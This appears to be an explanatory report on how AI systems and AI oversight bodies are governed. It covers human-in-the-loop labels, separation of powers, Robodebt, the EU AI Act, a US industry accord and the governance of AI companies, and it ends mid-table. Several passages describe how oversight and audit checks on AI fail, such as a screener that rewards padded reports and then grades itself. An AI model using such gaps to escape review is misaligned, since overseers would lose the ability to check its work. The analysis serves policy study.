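# Human and automated decision-making in AI oversight: separation of powers, concentration of control and human approval

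## What is being decided, and by whom

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means setting rules for AI systems, applying those rules, judging disputes about them and auditing compliance. Regulators, data protection authorities and courts do this work, and so do AI companies when they decide internally whether a model is fit for release. In this report, an oversight body is any public or private institution with such powers. The systems it oversees make or shape decisions such as who receives a welfare benefit or whether a bank grants a loan. An oversight body can also delegate part of its own work to an AI system, which makes it hard to tell who has decided what. The usual terms for the human role, "in the loop" and "on the loop", are of limited help in working this out.

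### Decisions by a system and decisions about it

Discussions of "human control of AI" tend to conflate two layers of decisions. System decisions are those an AI system makes or shapes while someone oversees it, such as refusing a benefit or running a command on a company's server. Oversight decisions are those the overseers make, such as setting a rule, licensing a deployment, suspending a system or hearing an appeal. The two layers call for different remedies. If a faulty system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, a caseworker can reverse that refusal, but the system keeps running. A regulator can suspend the system to stop the fault, but that doesn't get the claimant the money they are owed.

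Both layers appear in a dispute that reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose how it had weighted the elements behind it. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. These events all belong to the system layer.

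OQ then complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint about twenty months later, in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred questions of interpretation to the CJEU. The commissioner and the courts were making oversight decisions, and the parties disagreed about how far a court could review the commissioner's. SCHUFA argued that a court could check only whether he had met his legal obligations, chiefly the duty to process complaints. The CJEU ruled that his decision was subject to full judicial review.

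### An invented licensing agency

Suppose, as an example of the oversight layer, that companies need a license from an agency before they deploy certain AI systems. The agency receives 1,000 applications a month, and an AI screener reads each one and recommends approval or refusal. The agency's officials make four kinds of decision, and the screener is relevant to all of them.

| Kind of decision | What the agency decides | Where the screener comes in |
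|---|---|---|
| Rule-making | Which deployments need a licence, and what an applicant must prove | Someone must turn the rules into criteria that the screener can apply |
| Licensing | Whether to approve, refuse or attach conditions, and when to suspend a licence | It recommends approval or refusal |
| Appeal | Whether a refusal, or an approval that a third party contests, should stand | The appeal officer may or may not see its recommendation |
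| Audit | Whether licensed systems keep to their conditions, and whether the agency's own decisions were sound | Its errors are among the things that an auditor should look for |

The screener works inside an oversight body, but it is also an AI system that needs oversight. The two layers therefore describe a relation between decisions, not two kinds of institution. A mistake in one layer can also lead to mistakes in the other. If the screener wrongly recommends a benefits system for approval and the official agrees, the agency's approval makes possible every wrongful refusal that the benefits system goes on to make.

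### Four degrees of automation

The agency could use its screener in any of four ways:

- **Decision support.** An official studies the application, consults the recommendation along with other material, and decides.
- **Human in the loop.** The screener settles on an outcome, which takes effect only after an official approves it. A rule that demands approval by a named person is a human sign-off rule.
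- **Human on the loop.** The outcome takes effect by itself, but an official watches and can step in, for instance by blocking a licence within 48 hours.
- **Fully automated.** The outcome takes effect and no official is placed to stop it. Some writers call this "out of the loop".

The loop terms have long been used in the debate on robotic weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) distinguished weapons that use force only on a human command (in the loop), weapons whose operator can override them (on the loop), and weapons that need no human input (out of the loop). It counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because their supervision was so limited. The organisation's later report, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), describes autonomous weapons without relying on the loop terms, as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human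 inputs.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a sharper test, which is to ask what would happen without the human. If no decision could take effect, the human is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision would go ahead anyway, but the human could have prevented or changed it, the human is on the loop and works as a switch. On a day when the agency's official is ill, applications would pile up if the official is a gate, but licences would still go out if the official is a switch.

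Engineers have often ranked such arrangements by how much authority the machine has. On one influential scale, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux object that this small step changes the kind of role the human has, because a computer that gets no response does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6.

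Under Baum and Laux's test, decision support falls in the same category as sign-off, because nothing happens until the human acts. They give the example of a judge who weighs a computed risk of reoffending before passing sentence. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) divides systems differently. It calls a system "AI-in-the-loop" if a person keeps final decision authority, the recognised power to make a decision that others must act on. It reserves "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and a person comes in selectively, to supervise, validate or take over hard cases. "Human in the loop" can thus mean a person who must approve every decision or one who is brought in only occasionally, so a buyer who finds the phrase in a contract should ask which meaning applies.

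Different functions of one system can also need different labels. Baum and Laux describe a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routing. The driver may still influence braking by adjusting the brakes' sensitivity in advance, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. An official who sets the screener's pass mark has this kind of influence. She can affect more licences than a colleague who reads the files one by one, even if she never opens a file herself.

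An override is a human decision that departs from what the automated system recommended or did. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as reprinted in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), requires that the people assigned to oversee high-risk systems be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output.

Escalation means suspending a decision and passing it to a higher authority, usually a human. A junior official can escalate a case, and so can a machine if its designers have provided for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, gives the example of a welfare system that finds a conflict between income records and the income a claimant declared. The system should alert an operator and, where necessary, hand over the case. But the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*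 (2025) warns that a system can register high uncertainty and still proceed if nobody built in a way to defer.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. It explains how a person can have clear authority to override a system and hardly ever use it.

### Four cases in which the label misleads

OQ's loan application was formally a case of decision support, in which the bank decided and SCHUFA only supplied information. But the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a consumer's loan application in almost all cases where the score was insufficient. The CJEU therefore held that where a score plays a determining role in granting credit, producing it is an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would owe the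 applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank generally would not know how the score was produced. The ruling does not treat all decision support as automated decision-making. Whether it applies depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score in practice, which nobody can determine by examining the software.

The Durham Constabulary, an English police force, kept a human in the loop when it deployed the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) in 2017. The tool sorted people into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, which made them gates in Baum and Laux's sense. The EDPS reports that officers frequently followed the tool, and treats this as a classic case of automation bias. Frequent agreement alone is weak evidence of that bias, because an officer who studied each file closely would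 also often agree with a tool that was often right. The cases in which the tool was wrong would be more informative. The EDPS still sensibly advises that where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume automation by default and design its oversight as though the system acted alone.

The Boeing 737 MAX had humans on the loop. Its flight software, known as MCAS, adjusted the stabiliser automatically, and Boeing assumed that the pilots would handle anything that required judgement. The software sometimes pushed the nose down unexpectedly. According to the EDPS, poor transparency and inadequate training left pilots hesitating or struggling to override it in an emergency, which contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019. The pilots had come to distrust MCAS, so excessive trust in the software cannot fully explain the crashes. An override control helps little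 if the operator has not learned when and how to use it. Baum and Laux therefore call a person an overseer only if that person is both in a position to monitor and intervene and systematically prepared to do so.

Ofqual, the exams regulator, came close to full automation in 2020, when it used an algorithm to standardise the grades of school-leavers and younger pupils based on their schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group existed but had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, and the EDPS cites the case as an example of symbolic human involvement. People at Ofqual still made an oversight decision when they chose a rule that let a school's history affect a pupil's grade, and that rule settled many of the individual grades before the software ran.

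### Why the labels survive

Labels such as "human in the loop" can be useful to the people who apply them. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares the phrase to greenwashing, the practice of making a product sound better for the environment than it is. The paper also points to a legal incentive. Some GDPR safeguards apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation that names a human somewhere in the process may avoid them. *OQ v Land Hessen* makes this harder but still possible.

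The loop metaphor also causes some of the confusion. Wilson and colleagues explain that in robotics, a loop is a real circuit in which information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machinery. In ordinary speech, someone kept "in the loop" merely receives information and need not act on it. An official who gets a copy of each of the screener's reports is in the loop in the everyday sense but may be unable to stop anything. Wilson and colleagues want readers to ask whether the human takes part in training the system or in its live decisions, what effect the human has on those decisions, and what evidence supports the claim. Their paper is an argument about language, and the surveys and fieldwork that could measure how often the phrase misleads have only been proposed.

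The matter is likely to become more pressing as people move from approving decisions to monitoring them. In interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), practitioners agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to humans on the loop. One practitioner described gradually reducing human involvement in the energy industry as confidence in a system grows. These are only expectations, and in one defence case national law currently rules the shift out. But wherever the shift does happen, decisions will go through when an official is inattentive, instead of being held up until the official approves them.

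### Four questions for an oversight body

The invented agency, like any real oversight body that automates part of its work, has four questions to settle.

1. **How should it divide authority?** The officials who write the licensing rules could also grant the licences, hear the appeals and audit the results, or separate bodies could take these tasks.
2. **How would anyone notice that authority has gathered in one place?** Four separate offices offer little protection if they all defer to the same screener.
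3. **When must a human approve?** The agency could require sign-off on all 1,000 applications, or only on those where a mistake would do serious harm.
4. **How can it check that the approval was real?** At ten minutes a file, reading every application would take about 167 hours a month, roughly the whole working time of one official. If she also has other duties and still signs all 1,000, her signature shows that she was present and little else.

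European law does not yet settle in practice whether the human fallback is real. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) stresses that Article 14 of the AI Act requires a human who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. Until late 2027, on the paper's reading, whether the human actually has that ability will be settled by contract, if at all.

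## Separation of powers as a principle for overseeing AI

Separation of powers is the principle that tasks such as rule-making, licensing, appeals and audit should go to bodies that do not control one another. It comes from constitutional theory, where the bodies were kings, parliaments and courts. Much of the dispute about applying it to AI repeats older disputes about how separate the powers must be.

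### What Montesquieu, Madison and Ackerman proposed

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu distinguished the power to make laws, the power to carry out public resolutions, and the power to punish crimes and settle disputes. He held that political liberty is the peace of mind people have when they believe they are safe, and that it requires a government under which nobody has to fear anybody else. If one body both makes and executes the laws, people have reason to fear that it will make tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically. A judge who is also the legislator has arbitrary control over people's lives, and one who also holds executive power can behave like an oppressor.

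Montesquieu came close to describing a separate audit power. He thought the legislature should have no right to stop the executive, but should have the means to examine how its laws had been carried out. He also denied it the power to judge the person who carried them out, so the legislature could inspect and report but not punish.

In *Federalist, no. 47* (1788), Madison defended the draft United States Constitution against critics who accused it of blending the powers. He agreed that gathering all three powers in the same hands was "the very definition of tyranny", even if those hands were elected. But he denied that the separation of powers had to be complete. Montesquieu had taken England as his model, and the English king could veto laws and appointed the judges, so Madison concluded that Montesquieu objected only to one body holding the *whole* power of two departments. Madison then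 reviewed the American state constitutions and found none that kept the departments fully apart. Maryland's constitution declared that the departments ought to be "forever separate and distinct" but let the legislature appoint the head of the executive.

In *Federalist No. 48*, Madison argued that the departments of government will not stay separate in practice unless each has some constitutional control over the others. He called a separation that exists only on paper "parchment barriers", and the University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* explains that other forces must hold such a division in place. *Federalist No. 51* describes those forces. It argues that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so office-holders need both the legal means to resist encroachment and a personal motive for doing so.

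The principle is also a set of distinct prohibitions rather than a single rule (Sunstein, 2025). If each of three powers must keep out of the other two, there are six prohibitions, and adding audit as a fourth power makes twelve. Some may matter more than others. If an agency's rule-writers also run its audits, they may be slow to report that a rule is bad. It is probably worse if its licensing officers hear appeals against their own refusals.

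Theorists added audit as a separate power much later. In *The New Separation of Powers*, Ackerman (2000) argued against exporting the American model, with its separately elected president and congress. He preferred "constrained parliamentarianism", in which a cabinet governs for as long as an elected chamber supports it, and independent institutions, including a constitutional court, check both. One of these institutions would be an integrity branch that looked for corruption and similar abuses. He wanted its members well paid and its budget protected so that the politicians it investigated could not easily retaliate. The integrity branch is the closest constitutional model for a separate auditor of AI systems, though an AI auditor would look mostly for error and non-compliance.

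### Checks and balances, and separation of duties

Separation of functions determines who performs which task, while checks and balances give one body a limited say in another's task. If a licensing agency hands its appeals to an outside tribunal, it has separated a function. If the tribunal can also suspend a disputed licence until it rules, it has a check on the agency. Without checks, separated bodies may be able only to watch one another, which was Madison's worry. Waldron argues in *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* that separation is valuable apart from dispersing power or letting bodies check each other. A person subject to a decision benefits when a general rule is made first, an official then applies it, and a tribunal hears the objection, because each step is a separate occasion for thought and argument. A single undivided decision doesn't provide these separate occasions,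 even if many people share in it.

Separation of powers is easily confused with separation of duties, a company practice under which the employee who approves a payment does not also send it or reconcile the accounts. A software company may likewise forbid engineers from approving their own code. These controls guard against mistakes and fraud by individual employees, but everyone involved answers to the same chief executive and board, who can overrule any of them. An AI company whose safety team is separate from its product team has separation of duties, but it has separation of powers only if someone it does not control can make a decision that it must obey.

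Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, cites press reporting that OpenAI's safety staff warned against a plan to allow adult content for age-verified users, and that the company went ahead with it. Sawaf offers this only as an illustration, since it rests on a single news source. The staff may have been wrong about the plan, but either way the same organisation heard their objection and ruled on it.

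### The argument, premise by premise

The case for applying the principle to AI can be set out as follows.

1. A body that writes, applies and judges its own rules can excuse its own failures.
2. An AI system can fuse these steps, because one model may encode the rule, apply it and grade the result.
3. Bodies with different incentives and different information catch different errors.
4. Therefore different bodies should hold the functions of rule-making, execution, adjudication and audit.

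The conclusion also depends on the assumption that catching errors through separate bodies is worth the delay and expense of having them, which its advocates often leave out.

The premise about self-excuse is an old legal principle, *nemo iudex in causa sua*, which means that no one should be judge in their own case. Sawaf turns it into a claim about what governance means. He argues that a football team officiating its own match is not refereeing at all, and that drivers who issue themselves licences have no licences. He concludes that an AI company's oversight of its own models is not governance, and that better internal rules cannot make it so.

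Sawaf's argument proves less than he wants it to. A company's internal testers can find a dangerous fault and get it fixed, whatever we call their work, and he concedes that such work produces measurable improvements for contained harms. The better argument is that incentives make internal review weakest where a finding would cost the company a great deal, and those may be the findings that matter most to outsiders.

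The agency's screener illustrates the second premise. Suppose the rules require "adequate testing" before deployment, and officials leave the screener to apply this phrase to 1,000 applications a month. If the screener tends to rate long test reports as thorough, it will recommend padded applications for approval. If the agency then uses the same model to audit a sample of its recommendations, the model is likely to rate them as sound for the same reason. In practice, the rule has become "submit a long report", although no official adopted it and the audit does not reveal it.

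The premise concerns whether anyone independent looked at the result, and in the example nobody did. One can object that the screener holds no power in Montesquieu's sense, since people chose it, wrote its instructions, accepted its grades and can switch it off. Those facts are a good reason to keep these people answerable, but they don't show that anyone independent looked at the result.

The third premise is partly arithmetic. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faulty approvals. If their misses are independent, both will miss the same faulty approval only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If they always miss the same ones, both miss 20% and the second reviewer adds nothing. In general, if each misses with probability *p* and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the probability that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.2 and *ρ* at 0.5, both miss 12% of faulty approvals, three times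 as many as independent reviewers would. A second body is therefore more useful the less its misses overlap with the first's, and its place on the organisation chart is a poor guide to that overlap.

### Two proposals made for AI

Hamilton Mann, a visiting scholar in the Wharton Neuroscience Initiative, gives the most explicit recent version of this argument in *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (2026). He asks what happens when one algorithm sets its own operating rules, carries them out, and decides whether its results are acceptable. He calls for practical checks and balances to separate these powers. The idea comes from his book *Trias Algorithmica*, whose title plays on *trias politica*, the traditional name for the three powers of government.

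Mann has described the three algorithmic powers in two ways that do not quite match. In *Three Questions for Hamilton Mann, Author of Trias Algorithmica*, an October 2026 interview with Rosenstein, he defined them by a system's effects on people. He said AI systems have a normative power because the rules they induce shape how people behave and think, a power of action that is growing with AI agents, and a quasi-judicial power when an output stands as the only possible outcome of an assessment. Porchlight Books' *Trias Algorithmica* page instead defines the powers by how systems are made. Code, model design and optimisation targets form the legislature; compute, energy and training form the executive; and evaluation, auditing and benchmarking form the judiciary.

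The two meanings of "judiciary" call for different remedies. If it means evaluation and benchmarking, an independent testing laboratory would do much to separate it from the other powers. But testing a credit-scoring model before release does not help someone like OQ, the woman refused a loan because of her SCHUFA score, who needs somebody to reconsider her case. If the quasi-judicial power lies in outputs that nobody can contest, the remedy is an appeal. An overseer probably needs both independent testing and appeals, which is easy to miss when one word covers both powers.

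The production scheme's comparison of computing power and energy to the executive is also awkward. Whoever controls these resources may gain great leverage, but owning a data centre differs from applying a rule to a case. The company or public body that deploys the model is closer to Montesquieu's executive.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, February 2026) proposes dividing power among actors instead of functions. It argues that certain advanced AI systems have become centres of power in their own right and should count as a fourth societal actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. It calls this actor the "Digital Gorilla", after the gorilla in the room that policymakers fail to mention. Its framework tracks how five forms of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors. It calls for checks and balances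 among them, spread over many centres of authority as in a federation.

The proposal criticizes regulators for relying on analogies that treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, each of which brings its own rules. Product-safety rules, for example, focus on the point at which a system enters the market. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that by then designers have already made the choices that concentrate power, through the system's capabilities and architecture. This usefully adds to the argument from separation of powers, because it suggests that oversight bodies may carefully divide up the enforcement of rules while leaving the most important rule-making to whoever designs the model.

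The framework's weak point is its treatment of AI systems as a fourth actor. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say that their claim concerns what these systems do and attributes neither personhood nor consciousness to them. But checks and balances, as Madison understood them, work on office-holders who want to keep their positions and can be removed from them. A credit-scoring model has no obvious equivalent. Its developer and the bank that uses it do have something to lose, and treating the model as a separate actor could let them blame it when something goes wrong. The framework's map of where power collects can be useful without treating AI as an actor. The framework also assumes liberal-democratic states with market economies, as its proponents acknowledge.

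### Parliamentary government

Many free countries do not separate the legislature from the executive. In Britain and Japan, the cabinet depends on the support of parliament, and its members usually sit there. Montesquieu wrote that liberty would end if executive power went to a group chosen from the legislature, because the same people would share in both powers. Yet these countries are free, so the premise that fused powers lead to abuse looks too strong.

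Ackerman argues that parliamentary systems can separate powers somewhere other than between the legislature and the executive. Post-war Japan kept its cabinet dependent on the Diet, the Japanese parliament, but limited the Diet with a written constitution, a bill of rights and a supreme court. Germany and Italy, which had also recently been dictatorships, chose their own versions of constrained parliamentarianism. The lesson for AI oversight is that some powers need separating more than others. A single ministry might write AI rules and also issue licences without great danger, provided that it cannot decide appeals against its own decisions or control its auditor. Merging rule-making with execution can even help, since the people who apply a rule learn quickly where it fails. A regulator that wants to merge execution with adjudication or audit needs a much stronger justification.

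### Speed

AI systems can do damage faster than institutions can consult one another, so an agency that needs to consult a rule-maker, a tribunal and an auditor before suspending a dangerous system may act too late. Separate bodies also cost money, and they can pass responsibility to one another.

Montesquieu wanted a single person to hold executive power because the executive must act quickly, and he criticised the Roman tribunes' power to halt the government's actions for the harm it caused. Separation of powers does not require every body to agree before anyone acts. For example, a licensing agency could let one officer suspend an AI system within the hour, with the suspension lapsing after fourteen days unless a tribunal confirms it.

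This works only where the fast action is protective and can be undone. A licence wrongly suspended for two weeks costs the company money, which the agency might repay. When the fast action is itself the danger, as when an automated system sends out thousands of demands for payment, review comes late for everyone already affected. Sawaf proposes to deal with speed by connecting a "judgment layer" to the AI system while it runs. The layer would be outside the provider's control, and outside authorities could inspect both the system's behaviour and the layer's decisions. That would bring independent judgement closer to machine speed, but someone would have to write the layer's rules and correct its errors, so the same questions about who makes, applies and judges the rules would arise for the layer.

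### One model, one vendor, one body of evidence

The strongest objection to separating powers over AI is that, even if the principle is sound, it may be impossible to put into practice. A rule-maker, a regulator and an auditor may have separate statutes and budgets but all consult the same model. Even if they use different models, they may depend on one supplier. Stanford Law School's *Technology, Power, and ‘Constitutional Rot’* reports a September 2026 lecture by Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, on how technology is concentrating power. Its examples of government reliance on private companies include Palantir for foreign intelligence and Amazon for cloud computing. A court and the ministry it reviews could both lose access to their files if one such company failed or changed its terms.

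Reliance on the same evidence is harder to notice than reliance on the same supplier. Sawaf points out that outside regulators largely learn about AI systems through the reports and cooperation of the companies they regulate. Bank supervisors and drug regulators, he notes, have inside access to the processes they oversee. Without such access, an independent AI auditor can reason correctly and still depend on evidence that the audited company assembled.

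The remedy is to give overseers separate evidence and tools as well as separate institutional roles. An auditor should be able to demand original documents, run its own tests and, where it uses AI, avoid relying only on the model it is auditing. This adds to the cost and cannot remove every common dependency, since large models may share training data and therefore blind spots. Partial independence is still worthwhile, however. In the example above, cutting the correlation between two reviewers from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the rate at which both miss a problem from 12% to 8%.

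### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard case for the argument because the country had nearly everything the principle recommends, including an elected parliament, independent courts, a tribunal that reviewed welfare decisions and an ombudsman who investigated complaints about government. Yet for more than four years the scheme raised debts against welfare recipients using a method with no basis in law. The software was simple by current standards and involved no advanced AI.

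Centrelink, the welfare agency run by the Department of Human Services, calculated many benefits from a person's income in each fortnight, while the tax office held annual figures. Robodebt compared the two by spreading annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. A hypothetical recipient might earn A$26,000 in half a year of work, then claim benefits for the other half and truthfully report no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The system would then calculate that she had under-reported her income and owed money. Unless she could produce payslips, sometimes from years before, the department could raise a debt against her based on the discrepancy.

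Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Ministers approved the scheme in 2015 on a proposal to Cabinet that did not mention this problem. Before automation in 2016, staff checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year. Afterwards, the department issued about 20,000 notices a week. In effect, the executive had used software to replace the legislature's rule about fortnightly income with its own. A law firm's draft advice in 2018 also found against the method, but the department did not have it finalised.

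In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. Other members reached similar conclusions. But the tribunal did not publish its first-tier decisions, and they applied only to the case at hand, so the department could treat a finding that its method was unlawful as the loss of a single case. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where a ruling would have been public. It did not appeal, and it kept using averaging for everybody else.

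The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme in early 2017 and published a report that April. The report criticised the department's communications and the burden on recipients, and recommended improvements, but did not resolve whether averaging was lawful. The Royal Commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman's office. Although the Ombudsman was formally independent, it had relied on the departments it was investigating to understand the scheme, and the government could then cite its report as reassurance.

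The Federal Court could have ended the matter with a general ruling, but only after someone sued. In one 2019 challenge, the department recalculated the claimant's debt to zero, which left the court no dispute to decide. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that the method was unlawful. That November, in a case brought by Deanna Amato with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded, and the court declared her debt invalid with the consent of both sides. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, he recorded that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.76 billion in debts against some 433,000 people.

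A new government set up a Royal Commission in 2022, with power to compel documents and testimony. Its report of July 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and detailed the early legal warnings and how officials had handled them. Among other reforms, it recommended a clearer legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The Commission established what had happened more fully than any earlier inquiry, but only years after the harm.

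One reading of this history is that separation of powers worked, but slowly, because the executive continued despite its own lawyers' objections and gave way once a case was before a judge. Another is that the cause was dishonesty, which no institutional structure can cure. The institutional design is open to serious criticism on either reading. Madison assumed that office-holders would pursue their own interests, so checks should work even when officials are not candid. The scheme also went on raising debts during the more than two and a half years between Carney's ruling and the Federal Court's declaration.

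The failure was in how the bodies were connected. The tribunal understood the legal fault but could correct it only one person at a time. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme but could not halt it, and relied on the departments under investigation for information. The court could settle the question for everyone but did not yet have a case. A duty to publish tribunal decisions that found a systematic fault, and to answer or appeal them within a fixed time, would have addressed the problem more directly than a fifth independent body. So would an automatic pause on new debts once several tribunal members had rejected the same method. Both are checks in Madison's sense because they give one institution limited control over another's work. They would have made it much harder for the department to continue the scheme after losing the argument in private.

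## How current laws and companies divide oversight authority

Robodebt went on for years because the links between separate bodies were weak. Current AI regimes differ even in how many separate bodies they have. The European Union's AI Act gives authority to several public bodies, whereas US federal policy leaves most of it with the President and the companies. This difference matters most when someone wants to stop a release or when an auditor's findings are unwelcome to the company.

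### The European Union

The European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments sit, adopted the AI Act in 2024. They left some of the rule-making to the European Commission, the EU's executive, which can add uses to the list of high-risk systems unless Parliament or the Council objects. Private standards organisations are also rule-makers, because they write much of the technical detail and the law presumes that a company following their officially recognised standards complies with the parts of the Act those standards cover.

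National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. They can demand documents and order a company to correct a system or take it off the market. If another country's authority or the European Commission objects to an order, the Commission decides whether the order was justified. Most duties on high-risk systems begin only in late 2027, so little is known yet about how these authorities will act.

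The Commission itself enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, through its AI Office. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

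Under the EU AI Act, the Commission issues guidelines on what the rules mean, examines the model, decides whether the company broke the rules and sets the fine. There is a strong case for combining execution and audit here, since few people can evaluate such models and 27 national teams would compete to hire them. The Act also creates a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model, but the Commission does not have to act on an alert. The European Ombudsman can investigate maladministration at the Commission but, like Australia's ombudsman, can only recommend a remedy.

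Under the EU's AI Act, adjudication is separate from enforcement. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the Commission's fines, and national courts review the decisions of national authorities. Someone harmed by an AI system can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the Act creates no tribunal, so anyone seeking compensation must rely on other laws.

Outside audit is the weakest part of the scheme. A notified body is a testing organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products before sale. The Act requires one for some biometric systems, and for AI in products such as medical devices that already needed outside assessment. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. A scoring system like the one that lost OQ her loan could therefore reach the market without outside testing. Where the Act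 does require a notified body, the provider usually chooses which one to hire, and can take its next product to a more lenient competitor. The national authority can limit this risk by withdrawing its approval from a lax body, but only if it detects the problem.

### The United States

The United States has no federal statute comparable to the AI Act, so federal policy comes mainly from the President. In June 2026 he ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government could examine the most advanced models before their public release. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the accord is one page long and that the President called the approach "self-policing".

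Companies that signed agreed to four layers of control:

- Technical controls monitor models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that those controls work and has faults fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the team and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

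The board committee is the most useful of these, because it lets the auditor bypass the managers whose work it criticises. But all four layers operate inside the company or at its expense. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards. In effect, the signatories write the rules, apply them and hire the people who check the result. If a company ignores its auditor, the accord gives no outsider the power to intervene. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue businesses that deceive the public, so it might act against a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord, but this would enforce the safety promise only indirectly.

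The accord has only part of the oversight that US law requires for financial auditing. After the Enron scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. It also created a public board that inspects auditors and can discipline them. The accord has a rough equivalent of the committee but not of the board. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks a good question about the accord's outside assessments: "Who audits the AI auditors?" She has a commercial interest in the answer because she runs a firm that sells AI assurance.

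On 4 October the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities. This task does not include enforcement or give the group power over AI releases.

Some states have gone further. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. The state Attorney General can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give him the power to license or block a model, and it doesn't require an outside audit. The law firm Morrison Foerster said in July 2026 that Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits starting in 2028.

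Two Californian bills addressed who may act as an auditor. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, proposed that the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and offered certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way for people to report their misconduct. The proposals complement each other, because if a certificate protects a company in court, the state should be able to remove its issuer from the register.

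### Inside the companies

Where public law leaves a gap, a company's own structure determines who can block a decision. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing proportion of the directors, and eventually a majority. The trustees choose their own successors, so managers cannot simply replace them. The directors can replace the chief executive, but the Trust has no direct power to veto a model. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without its consent. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, so those shareholders now include public investors.

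OpenAI's arrangement is more direct, because its Safety and Security Committee can hold back a release until the company deals with a safety concern. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the committee under the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. But nearly all the other Foundation directors sat on both boards, so a dispute between the two would have been largely among the same people. In the previous section's terms, this is separation of duties with one real check, which is that the two attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its commitments.

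In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would address Sawaf's complaint that outsiders see only the evidence companies choose to give them. But a company that invites evaluators in can normally dismiss them. Dismissing them quietly would be much harder if they had a fixed term and the right to publish their findings or take them to a regulator.

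| Regime | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | Who judges disputes | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
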